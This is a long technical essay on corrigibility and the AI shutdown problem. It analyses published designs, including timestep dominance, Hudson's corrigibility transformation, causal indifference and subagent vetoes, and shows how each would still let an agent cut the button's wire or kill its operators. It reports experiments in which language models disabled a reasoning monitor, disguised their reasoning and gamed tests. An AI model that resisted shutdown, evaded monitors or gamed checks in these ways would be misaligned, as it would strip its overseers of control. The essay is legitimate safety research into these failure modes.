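The 2025 paper derives a broader condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Thornley compares this agent to a maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chances of shutdown. If the agent gives a full day any fixed weight $w$ above zero, plan A scores 100$w$ and plans B and C score 100.1$w$.

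Thornley acknowledges the gap with the example of a money-making agent that builds a lemonade stand in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The agent hasn't broken the rule, which forbids only attempts to prevent a press. Thornley is still optimistic, because misaligned agents are hard to control largely when they work against people's efforts, and this one doesn't, so people could probably prevent the by-product. That is plausible for a lemonade stand, which people can move without the agent stopping them, but less plausible for plan C, which leaves nobody to intervene.

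Repair is a harder case than damage. If the battery in the button is flat, replacing it lowers a full day's output from 100 to 99.99. Its only other effect is to make an early stop more likely. Replacing the battery is therefore dominated by leaving it flat, so training the agent to avoid dominated plans would train it not to make the repair.

Thornley suggests making it a goal in its own right to fix the button, so that a repair adds to the agent's utility. Agents with no preference about when they stop might learn this goal more reliably than others would. Suppose a proper repair means connecting ten wires, but the agent's trained impulse is satisfied after nine. An agent that wants to stay on has a reason to leave the tenth loose, while one with no preference about when it stops does not, provided that the fake repair takes as much work as the real one. The design doesn't supply an incentive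 to preserve the button, but this is an argument that one would be easier to add.

The incentive to protect the wire has to come from what the agent values within trajectories of a given length, not from making it care a little about its chances of shutdown. Thornley points out that an agent that turns down a profitable theft because the theft would probably lead to shutdown would also disable its button if the sums and probabilities were the same.

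### Trammelling

Incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off after a series of swaps. It might trade a 120-unit day for an early stop, then trade the early stop for an 80-unit day, because it has no preference between the options in either swap. Thornley's remedy is resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it.

But an agent that can commit to a plan can also use such swaps to its advantage. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls this "trammelling". Suppose a day ends with 80 units of output with probability 0.3, with 120 units with probability 0.2, and with a press of the button otherwise. The agent commits to pressing the button itself in a third of the 80-unit cases, and to preventing a fifth of the presses and turning those days into 120-unit days. The chance of a press is still 0.5, but the average output of an unpressed day has risen from 96 to 104.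 The agent has gained this output by overriding some of people's decisions about whether to press the button.

Thornley replies in the comments that trammelling can only create preferences where the agent had none. It can't reverse an existing preference, and timestep dominance already makes the agent prefer leaving the button alone. A reversal would require the agent to treat some outcomes as impossible at first and possible later, which a competent reasoner wouldn't do.

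This reply works if manipulating the button is always dominated. In the example above it isn't, because the swaps raise expected output given a full day. If they don't lower expected output on days that end early, the manipulative plan dominates. If they do, neither plan dominates and the agent needs another principle to choose between them. This is the news-management problem again, and Thornley hopes that additional principles will solve it. Sami Petersen, whose work on incomplete preferences prompted the essay, maintains that the agent won't shift probability towards either kind of outcome. The exchange ended with a request for someone to work through such a case step by step.

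### Accepting shutdown while planning to refuse it

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticises Thornley's agents for losing performance and for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Hudson instead proposes a way to build a corrigible version of almost any goal. The aim is for the AI to accept goal updates, including shutdown, that arrive through designated channels.

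In Hudson's example, an AI crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers don't intervene, the AI walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If they forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward acceptance instead, it goes back over the tile to get itself shut down.

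The new goal comes from the old one in four steps:

1. Add a choice to every action $a$. The version $a_0$ rejects any update and $a_1$ accepts it. Rejecting costs nothing.
2. Estimate $Q(s,a_0)$, the total future reward under the old goal if the AI takes the action in situation $s$, rejects updates and goes on pursuing that goal.
3. Pay the AI this amount as soon as it selects the action, whether it chose to reject or accept. The AI cares only about this immediate reward.
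4. Add a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting.

The new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot \mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

where $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if the AI accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. The detour now scores badly, because an AI that can refuse for free gains nothing by disabling the requests. The bonus makes accepting better than refusing, so the AI walks straight to the target and stops if asked.

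In the factory example, an AI that could refuse shutdown would expect 100 units from plan A and 100.1 from B or C. If the bonus for accepting updates, $\delta$, is 1, the scores become 101 for A and 101.1 for B and C. The AI therefore strips the wire or kills the operators, even though it would accept a request if one could still reach it. A larger bonus wouldn't change its choice, because it would raise all three scores equally. The AI would also leave a flat battery alone, since that scores 101 and replacing it scores 100.99.

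Hudson claims that the transformation satisfies four of the five formal desiderata from *Corrigibility*, and that an extension covers the fifth, which concerns new agents. This is compatible with the factory result, since none of the five requires the AI to keep the button in working order. Hudson's own definition doesn't require it either. Under that definition, a goal is corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive updates never changes which actions are best. Plan B is best with or without such a guarantee, so a goal that leads the AI to strip the wire can still count as corrigible.

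Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the standard of the original goal, if that goal is certain to survive updates. Plan A would yield 100 units instead of 100.1, so a goal that protected the wire would count as slightly worse. The design's main appeal is that it loses no performance to corrigibility, but this also means it cannot add a preservation incentive that the original goal lacks.

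Hudson warns in a footnote that the goal doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates at zero cost, so whoever builds the update channel must make disrupting it at least slightly costly. Plans B and C have a negative cost. Hudson also says that an AI may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and points to work on making AI systems act conservatively. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown, which helps only if the designers got that part of the goal right.

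Hudson uses the same method for successor agents and calls this extension recursive corrigibility. The AI scores its actions as if it could also reject updates to every agent descended from it, so building agents that accept updates has no disadvantage. Hudson then subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an agent without this property. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst values of $Q$, so no gain can outweigh it.

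For the penalty to work, the designers must know which actions create such agents. Hudson assumes a known set, and suggests approximating it for now as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That approximation would miss the hastily written machinery software from *Corrigibility*, since writing a control program needn't involve training anything. A similar penalty on damaging the button would give the AI an incentive to preserve it, but would require a list of damaging actions. Hudson argues elsewhere that nobody can list every way of blocking a shutdown signal.

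### Experiments with detours and monitors

Hudson tested the transformation in two grid environments and on language models. The first environment had two shutdown tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of stopping the agent and a button that disabled the tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, which the agent was supposed to leave working. Hudson trained each of five designs from 64 random starting points. With the designated tile active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 to 92 per cent of runs, about as often as the tile sent a signal. The other designs all accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs.

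Forcing agents to obey their shutdown signal taught them to cut it off. When the designated tile was the only active one, agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button to disable it in about 80 per cent of runs.

In the second environment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted about 98 per cent of these updates, while standard agents rejected about 95 per cent. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well, but they often ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for an update.

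In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they were told simply to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, but let the monitor catch them.

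In the first grid and the language-model test, the only benefit of interfering with shutdown was avoiding it. Disabling the tile required a detour, and disabling the monitor did not otherwise help with the task. The results are good evidence that the transformation removes a motive to resist. Testing for incidental damage would require placing the button that disables the tile on a shortcut to the target.

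### A restatement without repair or preservation

Thorstad restates the shutdown problem as designing an agent that, in certain circumstances, shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. This version replaces the button with a request and now allows the agent to encourage people to ask for shutdown. In the "catastrophic" version, the circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

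Thorstad sets repair and preservation aside because the paper is about whether AI systems would resist being turned off. That restriction is fair for criticising theorems about resistance. But Thorstad takes up the question because of an objection to fears about AI, which is that people could shut down a malfunctioning system. This objection assumes that people would still be able to request a shutdown.

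An AI could satisfy the catastrophic version even if people couldn't stop it. Suppose plan C's exhaust killed everyone on Earth instead of only the operators. No one would be left to request a shutdown, so the AI would have no request to disobey. It also wouldn't have tried to prevent a request, since its only aim was a shorter vent, and it would have pursued its goal competently. So even if Thorstad's version of the problem is easy to solve, that doesn't show that people could stop an AI before a catastrophe.

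Thorstad also asks whether safety measures are worth the lost performance. For neutral agents, the loss can grow without limit as longer runs become more valuable. Keeping the factory's wire and operators intact means giving up 0.1 units out of 100.1.

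## Treating the button press as an uncaused event

An AI that prepares to be stopped has a reason to keep the button's wire working, because it can't obey a press that it never learns about. Utility indifference removes this reason by having the AI plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Another family of designs has the AI prepare both for a press and for no press, but treat the press as an uncaused event, so that nothing it does seems to make a press more or less likely. Unlike utility indifference, timestep dominance or Hudson's transformation, these designs make the AI give up some output to preserve the wire. Most of them give it no reason to preserve the people who can press the button.

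### A die that overrides the button

Jessica Taylor described such a design in 2016, and Carey and Everitt later formalised it as "causal indifference". Taylor imagines a three-sided die, $X$, that nobody can see. With a small probability ε it lands on $a$, and an invisible mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it lands on $b$, and the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise the die has no effect and the button works normally. The AI sees whether the button goes down, but not how the die landed. Its utility function is

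$$U = q\,[X=a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X=b]\,U_S$$

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. When the die has no effect, which is nearly always, $U$ is zero whatever the AI does. The AI therefore chooses its actions entirely for the sake of the rare worlds in which the mechanism controls the button. Pushing or guarding the button achieves nothing in those worlds, so the AI has no reason to do either. If the button goes down, the only such world left is the one where the die landed on $b$, so the AI pursues $U_S$ and stops. It does this even though a person almost certainly pressed the button.

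The die is a way of writing the do-operator into a utility function. The AI's expected utility is ε times

$$q\,E[U_N\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{unpressed})]+(1-q)\,E[U_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pressed})]$$

and the constant ε doesn't affect which plan is best. With $q$ very close to 1, the design becomes a variant of utility indifference. With $q$ at one half, the AI prepares equally for both cases. Until it sees the state of the button, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions, because it will soon find out which function to pursue.

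In the factory, let $U_S$ be 50 if the AI learns of a press and stops, and 0 if it doesn't learn of it. With $q$ at one half, the plans score as follows:

- Plan A, which leaves everything intact: ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75
- Plan B, which strips the wire: ½ × 100.1 + ½ × 0 = 50.05
- Plan C, which kills the operators: ½ × 100.1 + ½ × 50 = 75.05

Plan B now loses badly to plan A and would have to yield more than 150 units to beat it. The AI would also replace a flat battery in the button, since it loses 0.01 units by doing so and would lose 50 from a dead button in the case where the press happens. It would write the careful version of the construction software that Soares and colleagues describe, because machines that keep running after a press count at full weight. The trick with the coin and the mechanical arm also stops working, because under do(unpressed) the coin still lands heads half the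 time, whatever the AI has attached to the button.

But plan C scores highest, by 0.05. When the die lands on $b$, the button goes down even though the operators in the control room are dead, the signal arrives, and the AI stops exactly as it would have if they were alive.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces an AI that obeys and keeps the human vigilant, under two conditions. First, at least one way of behaving must leave the AI able to obey. Second, once the penalty for failing to stop is large enough, any behaviour that scores best must keep the human vigilant and leave the AI safe to switch off. The first condition is weaker than its counterpart in their theorem on utility indifference, because a plan like A only has to exist and needn't be the best one for the task. The second is essentially the same in both theorems, and plan C still violates it. They also note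 that causal indifference doesn't give the AI an incentive to inform the human properly.

### Bad bets and bombs

Taylor identified two failures, and both come from the AI ignoring nearly all of the real probability.

One problem is that the AI makes bad bets, because it acts as if the button's state were unrelated to whether people try to press it. Suppose the factory AI is offered a bet that applies only on days when the button stays up. The AI wins 20 units if the operators pushed the button and it failed to move, and loses 1 unit if nobody pushed it. The operators push with probability 0.1, so under do(unpressed) the AI values the bet at 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units. In reality the button works, so the AI never wins and loses 1 unit every day that nobody pushes it.

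The other failure is more serious. People who push the button and find that it doesn't move will try to stop the AI some other way, such as with bombs in Taylor's example. Their attempts lower $U_N$ in the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, which are half of what the AI cares about. The AI therefore prefers policies that keep people from resorting to bombs after the button fails, for instance by manipulating them psychologically.

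Suppose the operators in the factory can cut the power at the mains if the button jams, which brings output to zero. They push the button one day in ten, so plan A is worth only 90 under do(unpressed), and its total falls from 75 to 70. Plan C stays at 75.05 because dead operators can't cut the power. The AI would now kill them even if plan C yielded only 91 units. Their deaths were previously a by-product of a plan that yielded a tenth of a unit more, but now the AI has a motive worth ten units to get rid of them. That motive comes from the possibility of the button jamming, which will almost never happen.

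Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic. Taylor would prefer a version of indifference that doesn't rely on a causal counterfactual, if one exists.

### Two subagents, each with a veto

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed dividing the AI into two subagents with separate goals. The task subagent maximises $E[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{unpressed})]$ and the shutdown subagent maximises $E[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pressed})]$, both conditional on what the AI has observed. The subagents must agree on every action, and if either refuses, the AI takes a default action. Tom Everitt, writing as tom4everitt, commented that the design seems closely related to Taylor's. The main difference is that Taylor adds the two expectations, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other.

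Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about this AI. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence against each other on the state of the button. The task subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it will certainly be pressed. Each therefore expects to lose nothing by agreeing to give full control to whichever of them turns out to be right. After a press, the whole AI pursues $U_S$.

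Wentworth and Lorell also claim that the AI's first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. An AI that built an unstoppable successor would do badly on $U_S$ after a press, so the shutdown subagent would veto building one. Finally, they claim that the AI won't manipulate the button, since neither subagent's plans contain anything that could influence it. They are least confident of this last claim, because bets with outside parties who reason normally might give the AI a stake in the outcome.

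In the factory example, the default is to idle all day with the machines on. This produces nothing and scores 40 on $U_S$, slightly less than a proper stop.

| Plan | Task subagent, under do(unpressed) | Shutdown subagent, under do(pressed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: idle all day | 0 | 40 | happens if the subagents don't agree |
| A: leave everything intact | 100 | 50 | both prefer it to the default |
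| B: strip the wire | 100.1 | 0 | the shutdown subagent vetoes it |
| C: kill the operators | 100.1 | 50 | both prefer it to the default |

The veto stops plan B however much copper is worth. But the task subagent prefers C to A by 0.1, and the shutdown subagent has no preference between them. Any sensible bargain accepts a change that helps one side and doesn't hurt the other, so the AI kills the operators. Taylor's problem with bombs also applies here. If living operators would cut the mains when the button jams, the task subagent values plan A at only 90, and the shutdown subagent still has no objection to C.

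The default needs to be chosen carefully. If it scored 50 on $U_S$, as "do nothing" might well do, the shutdown subagent could never gain by agreeing to anything else and might veto every plan.

With two subagents, the design covers a single moment at which someone might press the button. Once that moment has passed, nothing protects the wire. For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for every time $T$ at which the first press might come, and another for the case where it never comes. The subagent for time $T$ maximises

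$$E[U_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{unpressed before } T,\ \text{pressed at } T),\ \text{observations}]$$

and each has a veto, so the AI can't strip the wire on Monday just because nobody pressed the button on Sunday. A commenter worried that this would rule out investment. A subagent that is certain of shutdown at the second step sees the cost of an investment but never the return. Wentworth replied that the shutdown subagents don't share the task's utility function. A plan could cost the task 1 now and return 10 at every later step without making any difference to $U_S$.

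Another commenter asked how a subagent can keep reasoning after it sees the opposite of what it was certain of. Wentworth answered that the AI as a whole needn't believe anything false, because the do-operator is part of the machinery that makes its plans. Taylor's bets are still a problem, since the AI acts on those plans. As a possible first fix, Wentworth suggested adding a subagent that uses the ordinary model of the world and cares only about winning bets inside the AI. It is unclear whether this subagent would bring back a motive to influence the button.

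### What the subagents would agree on

Wentworth and Lorell leave the bargaining procedure open. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried a standard one. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the option with the highest product of their utilities, which in A.H.'s version gives a single utility function for the whole AI:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=U_N(a_1,a_2)\cdot U_S(o,a_2)$$

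If $U_S$ is zero whenever the AI ignores a press, the product is zero too, so the AI obeys. But before the press, the AI maximises an ordinary expectation, in which the probability of a press depends on its first action. It therefore has the usual reason to change that probability.

A.H. works out when this reason is strong enough to act on. Let $p$ be the probability of a press, $v_B$ the AI's utility if the press comes and $v_N$ its utility if it doesn't, with $v_B$ the larger. An alternative action lowers these utilities by ε and Δ but raises the probability of a press by δ. The AI prefers it if

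$$\delta > \frac{\varepsilon p+\Delta(1-p)}{v_B-v_N+\Delta-\varepsilon}$$

With $v_B$ = 0.8, $v_N$ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.03 whether or not the button is pressed, the right-hand side is 0.1. The AI would therefore accept the loss if doing so raised the probability of a press by more than ten percentage points. If $v_N$ were larger than $v_B$, the AI would accept a loss to make a press less likely. Making the two values equal requires something like utility indifference, which has its own problems.

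A.H. didn't offer this as a refutation, and said the role of the counterfactuals in the original proposal was unclear. Wentworth replied that the do-operations were "the main piece missing". They remove the problem because, when each subagent calculates its utility under its own intervention, the bargain doesn't depend on the probability of a press, so there is nothing to gain by changing it.

Nash bargaining with the do-operations in place still chooses plan C. Measured from the default, plan A gives the task subagent a gain of 100 and the shutdown subagent a gain of 10, for a product of 1,000. Plan C gives them gains of 100.1 and 10, for a product of 1,001.

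The veto doesn't completely protect the wire either. A milder version of plan B might take only some of the copper, so that one signal in ten gets lost. The shutdown subagent scores this plan at 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is worse than plan A but better than the default, so it has no reason to insist on the default. The outcome then depends on bargaining power, and Wentworth and Lorell would probably give most of that to the task subagent. In the weighted form of Nash bargaining that A.H. describes, the AI thins the wire only if the task subagent holds more than about 99.86 per cent of the power. That threshold is reassuringly high in this example, but it would be lower if there were more copper to take.

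All of this assumes the subagents bargain in good faith. One commenter pointed out that either could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share. Another expected them to try to murder each other before the button was pressed, since each would be better off without the other's veto. Among the unsolved problems Wentworth and Lorell list is that subagents could break out and act independently.

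### Protection begins at the point of intervention

Plan B fails and plan C succeeds because of where the intervention falls. Under do(pressed), the AI can stop properly only if everything downstream of the press works, so it protects all of that, along with the wiring the signal needs. It does not protect anything that matters only by making a press more or less likely, because the intervention has already settled whether the press happens.

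Two of Wentworth's replies to commenters seem to conflict. Wentworth confirmed to one commenter that the shutdown subagent would not veto the removal of the button, but wrote elsewhere that the AI would tamper with the button's signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent plans as if the button will be in the state it prefers, so a false reading can only hurt it.

The replies are consistent if the AI's model treats the button and its signal as separate variables. Removing the button changes the probability of a press, which the intervention overrides, while cutting the wire changes what the AI learns after a press. A real button is harder to separate from its signal, because pulling it off the wall may also remove the contacts that send the signal. Removal would score 50 on $U_S$ in a model where "pressed" directly causes the signal, but 0 in a model that includes the circuit, because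 no contact is left to close. The button's survival therefore depends on whether the subagents' idea of "pressed" matches the operators'. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to achieve that match and how to maintain it as the AI learns more.

The same rule applies when the intervention is moved from the button to its signal. A commenter suggested this move because subagents who were sure of the button but unsure of its signal might interfere with the signal. The commenter then noticed that an AI that expects the signal to arrive with or without receiving equipment won't bother to include that equipment when it copies itself, so the copies will have buttons that do nothing. In the factory, intervening on the signal raises plan B's score on $U_S$ from 0 to 50, which removes the veto.

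The button can also be pressed by accident. The essay *stop buttons and causal graphs*, which independently reinvents the same design, notes that the AI has no strong reason to avoid pressing its own button. The AI won't make a serious effort to press it, but if someone leaves the button on the floor, "it won't avoid standing on it". An accidental stop does much less harm than a severed wire, but it happens for the same reason.

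The rule has an exception for people who have a role besides pressing the button. If shutting down safely requires an operator to close a valve, killing the operators prevents a safe shutdown. Plan C might then score 20 on $U_S$, and the shutdown subagent would veto the plan. The AI would be protecting the operators only because they can close the valve. A second role can also give the AI a reason to act against them, as it does when the operators can cut the mains.

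### Intervening on the attempt to press

If protection begins at the point of intervention, an obvious move is to intervene earlier. *Stop button*, an essay posted online in 2021, does this by imposing the human's attempt to press the button instead of the press itself. Its utility function is

$$U = B_s + V_f$$

$B$ records whether someone presses the button and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, and $V$ is the original, possibly unsafe task utility. The subscript $s$ means "if, counterfactually, a human tries to press the button", and $f$ means "if no human tries". The AI aims to make any attempt succeed and to do its task if there is none. It has no incentive to influence whether anyone makes an attempt.

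Two more plans for the factory, each yielding 100.1 units, help compare the possible points of intervention. Plan D bricks up the doorway to the button because a solid wall holds heat better. Plan E removes the gauges from the control room for use elsewhere, so the operators can no longer see what the factory is doing. The table gives the value of each plan when the intervention calls for a stop, with 50 for a proper stop and 0 for none.

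| The intervention sets | B: strip the wire | D: brick up the doorway | C: kill the operators | E: remove the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the signal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| the button | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| the attempt to press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With the intervention on the attempt, plan A scores 100 + 50 = 150, while B, C and D score 100.1, so the AI keeps its operators alive and able to reach the button. *Stop button* lists this as a property of the design: the AI avoids killing people and tries to prevent others from killing them, because dead people can't act on a wish to stop it. If people grow so fond of the AI that they decide to destroy its button, the AI has a reason to talk them out of it.

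This depends on how the AI's model handles an attempt by a dead person. If the intervention moved a hand to the button, the press would succeed even if the person were dead. *Stop button* suggests that the AI keep separate models of physics and of people's minds, connected only through people's bodies. The intervention replaces the model of a person's mind with a model of a mind that wants to press the button. A dead body can't carry out what that mind wants, so the press fails and plan C scores 0.

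The protection also has a limit, because the design adds its two terms and a large enough gain in one outweighs a loss in the other. Stopping is worth 50, so the AI would kill the operators for a plan that yielded 151 units. A veto like Wentworth and Lorell's would remove this limit if the shutdown subagent planned for an attempt.

Such an incentive can be too strong as well as too weak. Someone on the way to the button might trip and die, which would lower $B_s$. If one attempt in a hundred fails, the AI should be willing to spend up to half a unit of output on watching people for signs that they want to stop it, so it can press the button for them. *Stop button* expects an elaborate monitoring system and calls this not terrible, but would prefer an AI less obsessed with the button. The same obsession could lead an AI to keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

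It also isn't clear whose attempts count. Read literally, "no human tries" gives everyone on Earth the power to stop the AI. If only people nearby count, it's unclear what happens when nobody is nearby.

The essay's definition of $B$ covers only the AI itself, so the AI has no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one of the essay's scenarios, the AI stops as asked while its drones kill everyone, and both terms of the utility function stay high. This failure comes from the definition, not from where the intervention falls, and Carey and Everitt's broader definition of shutdown would avoid it.

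This leaves Plan E, which scores 150.1, so the AI removes the gauges. The attempt to press is treated as happening whatever the AI plans, and whether or not the operators have any grounds for it. To protect what the operators know, the intervention would have to apply to an earlier step, their judgement that something is wrong. That is harder to define than whether a button is down, because even a wish to press the button requires a model of a person. Carey and Everitt point out that the definition of vigilance includes the human's true utility function, which nobody can write down. A follow-up essay, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, takes a more general approach, rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens.

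### Wishes that have ordinary causes

A critic in the comments on *Stop button* asked why such an AI would respect real people, whose wish to stop it always has causes. The critic imagined the AI setting up a machine to kill everyone, and people running for the button when they see it. The AI locks the doors, reasoning that it cares only about wishes that arise by miraculous intervention, and this one arose because people saw the machine.

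The essay's author replied that imposing a wish people already have changes nothing. If people are trying to press the button and the door is locked, $B_s$ is low because an attempt would fail, just as the current one is failing. The AI also gains nothing by disconnecting the wires and then pressing the button itself, since $B$ requires it to shut down. The author conceded that the design doesn't prevent the AI from building a second AI with no button.

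The AI does have a reason to find out which case it is in. The critic suggested that it could frighten people and see whether they run for the button. If they don't when any normal person would, the AI can infer that some intervention is stopping them and safely get on with its task. Another commenter expected the AI to destroy the button once it was confident that nobody wanted to use it. Suppose every imposed attempt came before noon. If the morning passed without one, the AI would know that it was in the case where nobody tries, and in the afternoon it could strip the wire without lowering $B_s$.

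Letting attempts begin at any time removes that deadline, much as the many-timestep version does for Wentworth and Lorell. *Stop button* also suggests having the AI choose each action separately, by the same formula, so that it always prepares for both cases and never concludes that it has learned which case is real.

The objection that held up best concerns training. The author proposed training the AI in simulations where an intervention fixes what people want, so that it never learns to manipulate them. Outside training, what the AI does affects what people want. The critic argued that a capable AI would notice this difference, and that its behaviour in the simulations would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in the world. The author at first expected a neural network to learn an exception for this kind of wish, but later admitted underestimating the problem.

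The AI may again accept bad bets, and here they are more dangerous. Someone could offer it $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. The AI may accept because it plans as if the unsafe act had no effect on the chance of shutdown, and the bet then gives it a reason to do the unsafe thing.

By the end of the exchange, the critic thought the proposal had the core of a good idea. The critic compared it with a design already familiar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early work on the shutdown problem took place. In that design, when someone presses the button, the AI starts acting as if it should stop, but it doesn't treat the button as evidence about whether it should. In the proposal, the AI does treat the button as evidence, so it "gains an incentive to keep the button around", but it also acts on a more fragile falsehood about what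 makes people press it.

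## Writing preservation of the button into the objective

A more direct way to protect the button is to penalize the AI if the button stops working. *Simplifying Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect this to be possible. It reserves the word "corrigibility" for an AI's lack of resistance to changes to its goals, because a ranking of end states can't easily capture that. Other useful properties don't have this problem, so designers can write them explicitly into the utility function. Whether the button works at the end is a fact about an end state, so it looks like a good candidate.

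### The price of a penalty

Suppose the factory's designers subtract $k$ units whenever the AI disables the button. If the AI also has utility indifference, plan A scores 100 and plan B scores 100.1 − $k$, so any $k$ above 0.1 protects the wire. Without indifference, plan A scores 90, so $k$ must exceed 10.1. The penalty must be part of the task utility, because the correction term in utility indifference would cancel a penalty in $U_S$.

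The required $k$ rises with what the AI could gain. If stripping the wire let the factory produce 5,000 units, $k$ would have to exceed 4,900. To choose $k$ in advance, the designers need to know the most the AI could ever gain by breaking the button, and they don't know this for a capable AI.

The penalty $k$ also has to be larger when a plan only risks cutting the wire. Suppose one plan yields 100 units and leaves the wire intact, while another yields 100.1 units but has a one in a thousand chance of cutting it. The expected penalty for the second plan is only $k$/1,000, so $k$ has to exceed 100 to deter it.

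The designers must also decide whether to penalise the AI for disabling the button or for the button being broken. An AI that loses points only for its own acts will leave a flat battery in place. If it loses points for a broken button, whatever the cause, it will replace the battery for 0.01 units, but it will also have reason to look for hidden faults. With $k$ at a million and a one in 100,000 chance of a hidden fault, the expected loss is 10 units, so the AI would sacrifice up to a tenth of the day's output for an inspection that removed the doubt. An inspection that leaves some doubt may be worth repeating. This waste grows with $k$, and it is what Soares and colleagues had in mind when they warned against preserving shutdown "at all costs".

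### Routes that the penalty doesn't name

A penalty for cutting the wire doesn't change plan C's score of 100.1 units, so the AI kills the operators. The designers can add a penalty for killing them, another for bricking up the doorway to the button, and another for removing the gauges.

Soares and colleagues considered and rejected a list of this kind, with penalties for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without one. In their example, an AI maximises one utility function but believes its programmers meant to give it another, so it benefits if they think nothing is wrong. A penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that don't meet the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if the search is likely to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling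 element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the orders. News outlets reported this as a real test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it. The story is therefore not evidence of how any system behaves, but it illustrates the objection well. Killing the operator and destroying the tower both stopped the orders that kept the drone from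 earning points, and the penalty covered only the killing.

Unlike the drone and the AI in the example from Soares and colleagues, an AI with utility indifference has no motive to escape its orders, which makes an incomplete list of penalized actions less dangerous. If a penalty rules out stripping the wire, the AI looks for another way to gain a tenth of a unit, and most of the ways it finds will be harmless, such as buying copper. But it has no reason to prefer the harmless ones. If the metal contacts inside the button are easier to get than copper from a supplier, and the penalty mentions only the wire, the AI takes the contacts.

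### Penalising changes in what the AI could achieve

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) tries to do without a list. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

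$$R(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the same quantity if the agent does nothing for one step.

In one of the paper's small grid worlds, an off-switch ends the run after a couple of moves unless the agent disables it. An ordinary agent disables the switch and goes on to its goal. An agent with the penalty leaves the switch alone, because staying on would greatly increase its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and the penalty applies to such gains. A variant that penalizes only losses of ability disables the switch. These toy results are now mainly of historical interest, but later designs use the same idea.

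In the factory, suppose the auxiliary goal is to make bottles, which would yield 100 units in a full day. With a one in ten chance that the button is pressed, the AI could expect 90. After plan B or C it could expect 100, so each plan incurs a penalty of 10$\lambda$. Without utility indifference, plan A scores 90 and the other two score 100.1 − 10$\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 1.01 deters both. Unlike a penalty for cutting the wire, this penalty also applies to killing the operators, because that too removes the risk of shutdown.

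The penalty protects the button less when the AI seems to be doing better, because a press is then less likely. If the chance of a press were one in 100,000, escaping it would raise the bottle score by only 0.001 units, but $\lambda$ would have to exceed 101 to protect the button.

Changes in ability can also cancel out. Suppose the operators do a tenth of the work in making bottles. Killing them raises the AI's expected output by removing the risk of shutdown but lowers it by removing their help. It could expect 90 units either way, so the penalty for plan C is zero. The same penalty discourages repair. Replacing the button's flat battery brings back the risk of shutdown and lowers the bottle score from 100 to 90, so the AI loses 10$\lambda$.

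### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi combines a direct test of the off-switch with a penalty on other changes. The setting is a version of the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to answer ON or OFF. The AI adds up five separate utilities, which the paper calls heads:

- $U_1$, deference: +1 if the AI waits for an answer, −1 if it acts without one or switches itself off.
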